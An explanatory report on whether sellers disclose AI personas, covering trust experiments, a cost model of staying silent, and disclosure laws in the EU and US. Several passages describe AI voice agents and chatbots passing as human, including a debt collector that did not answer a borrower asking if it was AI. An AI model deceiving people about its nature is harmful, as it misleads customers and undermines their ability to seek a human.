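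Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report a clear "AI penalty" both for messages written entirely by AI and for those written with its help. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews several other studies, which found penalties in news but effects in both directions in advertising. Those studies, like Schilke and Reimann's, used American, Dutch or British participants, so the size of the penalty in other countries is uncertain.

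The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), which reports two preregistered experiments with 1,637 people. One player had points worth 10 cents each and chose how many to send to another player. The points tripled on the way, and the receiver decided how many to return. Before the sender chose, the receiver wrote a message asking for trust, and half of the receivers could use AI to suggest words.

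Telling senders that AI had helped with the message made no significant difference to the points they sent or the trust they reported. In the first experiment, the data on reported trust were 37 times more likely under a model with no effect than under one with an effect. For points sent, the ratio was only 4 to 1. In the second experiment, senders sent slightly fewer points after AI-assisted messages, but disclosure didn't change the number they sent. AI users wrote faster, so they gained more trust per minute.

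Real money can't fully explain why this result differs from Schilke and Reimann's, because Purcell and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the writer. The type of task may matter more. People don't expect much effort in a stranger's short request for points, and the writer decided what to send. Schanke's voice-clone experiment, another game between strangers, also found no penalty. If the legitimacy explanation is correct, disclosure should reduce trust most when people think they are paying for someone's own work or judgement, as with a singer or a financial adviser.

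Disclosure can help when people are already suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues on summaries of research papers. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from instead of judging its quality. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Listeners who suspect every new singer of being AI might react the same way, which would reduce the advantage of not disclosing.

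### Repairing trust after exposure

Research on restoring trust distinguishes failures of competence from breaches of integrity. A mistake by an AI adviser is a failure of competence, and *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* suggests that the operator should explain the cause and show that it understands the error. Breaches of integrity need a different remedy. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* counts intentional dishonesty as such a breach, and passing off an AI as a person would qualify.

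Words alone may not be enough to restore trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites studies in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust in robots that repeatedly let people down. Robots that visibly improved ended up more trusted than they were at first. This is encouraging, but it is easier to see whether a robot has stopped dropping things than whether a seller has stopped lying.

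Nobody seems to have tested how a seller can recover after its AI persona is exposed. The Velvet Sundown offered only an explanation. A response that other people can check would be stronger. A producer could put a real name on the music, and a lender could let borrowers cancel any agreement they made with an undisclosed AI. A researcher could test these steps by exposing a persona in an experiment, randomly assigning the seller's response and offering participants another purchase a month later.

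### The seller's calculation

Suppose that each customer of an undisclosed persona is worth one sale. Let d be the part of that sale the seller loses by disclosing, e the loss if somebody exposes the persona, and p the chance of exposure. A seller who discloses loses d for certain, and one who stays silent loses p × e on average. Silence is therefore cheaper when p × e is less than d, or

p < d/e

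Luo's experiment suggests that d is 0.8. If the seller loses only the sale when exposed, e is 1 and the threshold is 80%, as in the earlier example of a lender. If the seller also loses three later sales, e is 4 and the threshold drops to 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured e for an AI persona in music or finance.

The 20% threshold assumes that disclosure does not reduce those later sales. This is plausible for a bank, because a customer who refuses a loan from an openly artificial caller may still get a mortgage at a branch, whereas one who feels deceived may move all their accounts. It is less plausible for a producer whose only product is an AI singer, because a listener put off by the label never becomes a fan. Disclosure then also loses 80% of the later sales, so d is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the threshold returns to 80%.

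| Situation | d | e | Silence is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure loses one sale | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| Exposure also loses three later sales, which disclosure would have kept | 0.8 | 4 | 20% |
| Disclosure loses 80% of the later sales too | 3.2 | 4 | 80% |
| As in the second row, but the disclosure penalty is smaller | 0.2 | 4 | 5% |
| As in the second row, plus a fine worth 12 sales | 0.8 | 16 | 5% |
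| The same fine, but only one exposure in four leads to it | 0.8 | 7 | 11% |

An anonymous producer risks even less, because they can drop an exposed persona and release music under another name. Publicity can also make up for some of the loss, as it seems to have done at first for the Velvet Sundown. But disclosure may do less harm than assumed in these examples. In the experiment with Chinese truck drivers, it had no detectable effect on interest in the loads. If d is close to zero, almost any chance of exposure makes disclosure the better choice.

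The chance of exposure depends on how many people meet the persona and whether they can warn each other. If, for example, one listener in 10,000 would investigate a singer and publish the result, the chance that at least one of n listeners does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 20% for 2,200 listeners and 80% for 16,000. A singer with a small audience could stay hidden for years, but a popular one is likely to attract someone who looks for concert dates and finds none.

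*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and at most 6% in any other category. People are poor at recognising AI text by its style, but some reviewers had noticed generated pictures or discovered that the author didn't seem to exist. Dibia didn't try to establish which books AI had written, so the accusations could be wrong.

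The consequences for those books seem mild. The book with the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Many buyers don't read the accusations or don't mind, so a seller can lose much less from a public accusation than the reactions of people who believe it would suggest.

AI detectors would make exposure more likely, and Schilke and Reimann recommend them for enforcing a disclosure rule. Without enforcement, only honest people lose trust by disclosing. But a detector that wrongly flagged a human musician would make an honest person look as if they had been caught hiding AI use, and being found out reduces trust the most.

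Phone calls are the hardest case because each borrower hears Anna separately. If the chance of exposure is 2% and disclosure loses the lender 0.8 of a sale, staying silent is more profitable unless exposure would lose the lender at least 40 sales. If angry customers accounted for 4 of those, a fine would have to be worth the other 36. If a regulator checked call recordings and raised the chance of exposure to 10%, the threshold would fall to 8 sales, and a fine worth 4 would be enough.

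## Laws that require AI to be disclosed: Article 50 and United States rules

The fine a seller risks for not disclosing AI depends on where the buyer lives. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so a mix of state laws and older federal rules on phone calls and advertising applies there.

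### Who owes what under Article 50

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. Suno is a provider, and a producer who earns regular royalties from an AI singer made with Suno is a deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who uses AI purely as a hobby has no labelling duty.

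| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The provider of a system that converses with people | The interaction is obviously artificial |
| Mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them | The provider of the generator | Standard editing that doesn't substantially change the original |
| Label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the label | The deployer | Lighter labelling for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |

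Deployers must also tell people when software is analyzing their emotions, which would apply to a bank that used it to judge callers' moods from their voices. Deployers must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Providers can mark content with watermarks and signed records such as Content Credentials. They must also offer a way to detect the mark, so a hidden watermark that only its maker can read isn't enough. Generators already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Any company that had no public detection tool when Indicator checked in August now needs one if the law covers its generator.

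The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, sets out how to mark and label content. Signing is voluntary. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suno, Udio, ElevenLabs and Spotify are not on the list, but Article 50 binds any of them that fall within its scope, whether or not they sign.

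The code comes with a free icon showing the letters "AI". Deployers may design their own label instead, as long as "AI" is its main visual element. Audio with no screen needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, interpret the Act. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 50 means.

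### A bank's voice agent

If a European lender's software phones borrowers as Anna, the duty to announce an AI clearly applies. The European Commission lists voice assistants and chatbots in finance among its examples, and the duty covers phone calls and conversations that the AI starts. The announcement must come by the start of the first interaction. Telling customers after the sales pitch, which Luo and colleagues suggest could soften the disclosure penalty, would therefore break the law.

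Under the guidelines, a mention in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a tone at the start of the call or a vague word such as "assistant". A European bank with an assistant like Erica would have to call it an AI and not just a "virtual assistant", whereas the name "Klarna AI-assistant" already largely meets the requirement. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, so Anna would have to name the lender.

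One announcement is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. The AI debt collector that Choi and colleagues studied didn't answer when a borrower asked, which would be unlawful in the EU.

The lender in that study might have argued that its synthetic voice was obviously artificial, but this would probably fail. The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases where almost no doubt remains, and excludes systems that vulnerable members of the public may use. Borrowers include elderly people and people who know little about AI. The exception is more useful for a coding tool sold only to software developers.

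Some customer service falls outside the duty:

- **Rule-based chatbots** aren't AI systems under the Act, so a bank's older chatbot needs no notice.
- **Employees who use AI to draft replies** don't need to disclose it if they properly review each message and send it themselves.
- **Software that transcribes and analyses calls**, like the program in the Patagonia lawsuit, doesn't converse with the customer. European callers would have to rely on data protection law.

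It is less clear who must make Anna comply. A lender that builds its own caller is the provider. If it buys one, the vendor is the provider, unless the lender modifies the system and runs it under its own name. A lender that only switched off the announcement in the settings might argue that the vendor was responsible. Under the guidelines, providers are responsible for keeping people informed for as long as the system is in service, so vendors have good reason to make the announcement impossible to remove.

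### An invented singer

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A fake Taylor Swift clearly fits this definition, but Mara, the invented singer whose portrait resembles nobody in particular, doesn't seem to.

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, the deepfake disclosure rule covers depictions of people who exist, "can plausibly exist" or could have existed, including realistic AI-generated personas. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, commenting on the earlier draft, concluded that a natural-looking fictitious person would be a deepfake. Bird & Bird's *When Marketing Meets GenAI* confirms that the final version kept this broad reading. The producer's intentions don't matter, so calling a project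 an artistic provocation, as the Velvet Sundown did, is no defence.

A producer could still challenge the Commission's reading in court. The word "existing" normally excludes invented people. The Commission also tests resemblance by comparing the content with the person it simulates, and there is nobody to compare Mara with. However, Article 50 aims to prevent deception, and an invented face can deceive people just as a copied one can. The Court of Justice often gives weight to a law's purpose, so the Commission's reading may well prevail, but this will remain uncertain until the Court rules on a case.

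Drawn characters such as Gorillaz and Hatsune Miku are excluded on either reading, since nobody takes them for real people. The Commission also excludes AI voices for fictional characters if the voices do not deceive listeners about who is speaking.

The exception for artistic works allows a less prominent label but still requires one. The Commission treats AI-generated music in the style of existing artists as a deepfake that qualifies for lighter labelling. It doesn't discuss a synthetic voice that resembles no particular singer, but the broad reading of "persons" extends to voices and performances, so the same treatment seems likely. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the producer could put the label beside the track, or on the packaging of a vinyl record, instead of opening the song with a spoken warning.

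Listeners must be able to notice the label without extra effort, so a line in Spotify's Song Credits, which they have to open, would probably not be enough. Spotify's AI Persona badge is easier to see, but Spotify decides where it appears, and a platform that only distributes other people's content has no labelling duty under Article 50. The Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve labels. It suggests that deployers use contracts with their distribution partners to ensure that labels reach the audience. A large record company could negotiate such contracts more easily than a lone producer.

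Mara's portrait may need a more prominent label than her songs. Lighter labelling applies only when people can tell they are looking at something artistic or fictional. An image that passes for an ordinary publicity photo doesn't meet that condition, so the producer should probably put the icon on the picture itself. A video in which Mara recommended a bank's savings account would almost certainly need the full label, since the Commission gives the example of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product.

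Even a perfect label on the portrait, like a Content Credentials record, wouldn't show whether Mara exists, and her biography could still describe a childhood in Leeds. The rule on AI-written text doesn't cover the biography, because an artist's life story hardly informs the public on a matter of public interest, and a human may have written it anyway. Article 50 thus mainly regulates claims about how content was made, while much of the deception in an AI persona lies in the claim about who the artist is.

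EU consumer law may fill part of the gap. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, another law firm's analysis, warns that a missing AI disclosure could count as a misleading omission. A court would have to decide whether having a real singer is a main characteristic of a song. The buyers who sued over Milli Vanilli evidently thought the singers' identity mattered, but European courts aren't bound by an American settlement.

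Content generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label, though the Commission encourages one. This exempts the Velvet Sundown's three 2025 albums and the original portraits of its members. A dishonest producer could also claim that a new song was made before that date. Living outside the EU doesn't exempt a producer's new releases, because the duty applies to anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes in the EU, for example by posting them on a website open to the world.

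### The right to ask for a human

Directive 2023/2673, an EU law on financial services sold at a distance, gives customers a separate right. According to the European Parliament's summary, they can request human intervention when a seller uses online tools such as robo-advice or chatbots, to better understand how the contract would affect their finances. Member states have had to apply the directive since 19 June 2026. Customers can use the right before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human must speak the language in which the seller gave the pre-contract information.

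The directive makes Klarna's promise of a human agent partly a legal obligation in the EU. But it wouldn't solve most of the problems in the CFPB's complaints, because it covers understanding a contract, not getting a problem fixed.

Two other limits on this right matter for Anna. It concerns online tools, and a phone call may not count as one. The directive also gives way to more specific EU laws. Loans usually fall under the Consumer Credit Directive, which contains its own right to human intervention, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* notes. A new version of that law, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for a human when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

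The right to speak to a human depends on the duty to disclose AI, because customers who think they are talking to a person won't ask for one. A lender would violate both if it responded to a customer's request for a human by connecting them to Anna without disclosing that Anna is an AI.

The same directive requires companies that sell at a distance to put an easily found withdrawal function on their websites. Customers can normally cancel a distance contract for financial services within 14 days without giving a reason. If they discover in that time that their adviser was an AI, cancelling is more practical than proving deception.

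### State laws in the United States

US states differ widely on what counts as a violation. They also revise these laws often, so the descriptions below reflect the law at the end of 2025, including start dates then planned for 2026.

**California's bot law**, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A prosecutor has to prove that the seller intended both to mislead people about the bot's identity and to deceive them about the content of the message. A lender that never mentioned AI could reply that it only wanted to save on wages. A seller that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law covers websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover a telephone call from Anna.

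**Maine's law**, in force since September 2025, applies regardless of intent. A business may not use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless it gives clear notice. The definition covers spoken and written conversation, and a breach counts as an unfair trade practice. Anna would need to disclose in Maine. The chatbot in Choi's study might not have to, if its voice was as easy to recognise as the researchers believed.

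**Utah** passed a disclosure law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. A business must disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks, which does little for customers who don't suspect it. People in state-licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect sensitive data or give financial advice. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation.

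**New York's law on synthetic performers** comes closest to explicitly covering invented people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, to take effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The law defines this as a digitally created figure who seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. Mara clearly fits this definition because she doesn't resemble an existing person, whereas the EU definition is based on such a resemblance. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

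But the New York law covers only advertisements, and it exempts audio-only ones. A bank's video advertisement with an invented spokesperson therefore needs a disclosure that a radio advertisement with the same persona doesn't. Mara's songs and profile aren't advertisements in the ordinary sense. The law also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works if the figure appears in the work in the same way. It is unclear whether a video promoting Mara's album would qualify for this exemption.

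California also has an equivalent of the EU's marking duty. Its AI Transparency Act, which the legislature postponed until 2 August 2026, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool. From 2027, large social media platforms, among others, must show users the provenance data they find. The definition of these platforms doesn't clearly include music streaming services.

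### AI voices on the phone and in testimonials

The main American rule on AI callers is about consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A business therefore needs prior consent for most such calls to mobile phones, and written consent if it is selling something. The message must identify the business at the start. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was deliberate.

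None of this requires Anna to disclose that it is an AI. Under long-standing FCC policy, borrowers who put their mobile number on a loan application have generally consented to calls about that loan. The lender can then have Anna call them about a late payment and give the lender's name, while they still believe Anna is an employee. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI use when they ask for consent and at the start of each call, but it had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

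Courts may not follow the FCC's 2024 ruling. In June 2025, in a case about faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of this law. Judges could therefore decide whether a conversational AI has an "artificial" voice. The ordinary meaning of the word supports the FCC's interpretation, but a company facing thousands of claims would have good reason to argue otherwise.

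The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule that applies more directly to some personas. Since October 2024 it has prohibited testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists. A lender couldn't publish a video in which an invented customer describes refinancing a mortgage. The rule doesn't stop the lender from giving its caller an invented name, because the caller isn't posing as a satisfied customer.

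### Federal pre-emption

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt, or override, conflicting state laws.

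An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Maine's and New York's duties continue unless Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation displaces them. A federal standard could help sellers by replacing many rules with one. But it would weaken protection in states like Maine if it covered only what developers must publish about their models and not what a lender must tell a borrower.

### Fines and enforcement so far

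The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A one-person music business would presumably count as small. If the Velvet Sundown's estimated $24,000 in early royalties had been its whole income for the year, its maximum fine would have been $720.

This makes the fine a very weak deterrent for small producers. A producer who expects disclosure to reduce sales by 10% loses more by disclosing than by paying the maximum fine of 3%, even if the fine is certain. Repeated fines or removal from streaming services could change that.

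For a lender with an annual turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. If the lender earns €100 on each loan renewal and disclosure would lose it 80% of them, as in Luo's experiment, it gains an average of €80 per sale by not disclosing. If the chance of the maximum fine is 10%, the expected fine is €3 million, which equals the gain from 37,500 sales. A lender that made more sales than this through undisclosed AI callers would profit from not disclosing, unless it also lost customers or faced other claims.

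National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible only for some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a rival musician could report an unlabelled AI band. Article 50 has applied for only four months. The Commission's pages about it, updated in November 2026, cover guidance and signatories but no penalties, though a national authority may have opened an investigation without announcing it.

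The best-known American penalties concern the impersonation of a real person. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million because they displayed a false number. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had signed the calls with the highest STIR/SHAKEN grade, paid $1 million. Regulators can therefore punish a deceptive AI call without a law on AI disclosure, but here they relied on the false number, and a lender calling from its own number would not give them that evidence. California's bot law seems to have produced no prominent case, perhaps because intent is so hard to prove.

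Phone and chat agents would be fairly easy to test. An inspector could contact a bank's helpline and ask whether the agent was human, and in the EU the answer alone could establish a breach. Outbound calls are harder to test because an inspector would have to obtain recordings from the lender or borrowers.

### Are the duties too weak or too heavy?

The lack of agreed tests is a more serious weakness in the EU rules than the voluntary status of the code, because the duties themselves are compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* notes that providers will at first rely on their own methods to judge whether their marking works. The Commission's guidelines define a robust mark as one that software can still detect after common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as is technically feasible. Meta's results in the Reuters cropping test would be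 hard to defend under that definition, but without a shared benchmark, a company can choose tests that its own system passes.

Disclosure may also fail to protect people who receive it. The think tank interface recommended that the Commission's guidelines acknowledge the limits of disclosure alone and leave room for new research on AI persuasion. Article 50 doesn't require a lender to disclose that it designed Anna's calls to persuade. That kind of disclosure reduced persuasion in the British experiment with a campaign chatbot.

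The opposite complaint is that the duties cover too much. EASA (2026), which represents Europe's advertising self-regulators, considers its sector particularly affected by the labelling duty. Under the guidelines, an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it does in reality can be a deepfake, even if it shows no person. If the "AI" icon appears on many harmless advertisements, people may stop noticing it, including on the portrait of a singer who doesn't exist. The Commission warns of such "banner blindness" in its advice on chatbots, but its broad definition of a deepfake makes the problem more likely.

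Compulsory disclosure can also penalise honest sellers. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when it was mandatory. If every lender announces its AI callers, none gains an advantage by hiding them, and the remaining loss reflects customers' preferences. If only the honest ones comply, they lose sales to competitors who break the law. The burden on honest sellers therefore depends heavily on enforcement and is probably greatest in music, where dishonest producers risk only tiny fines.
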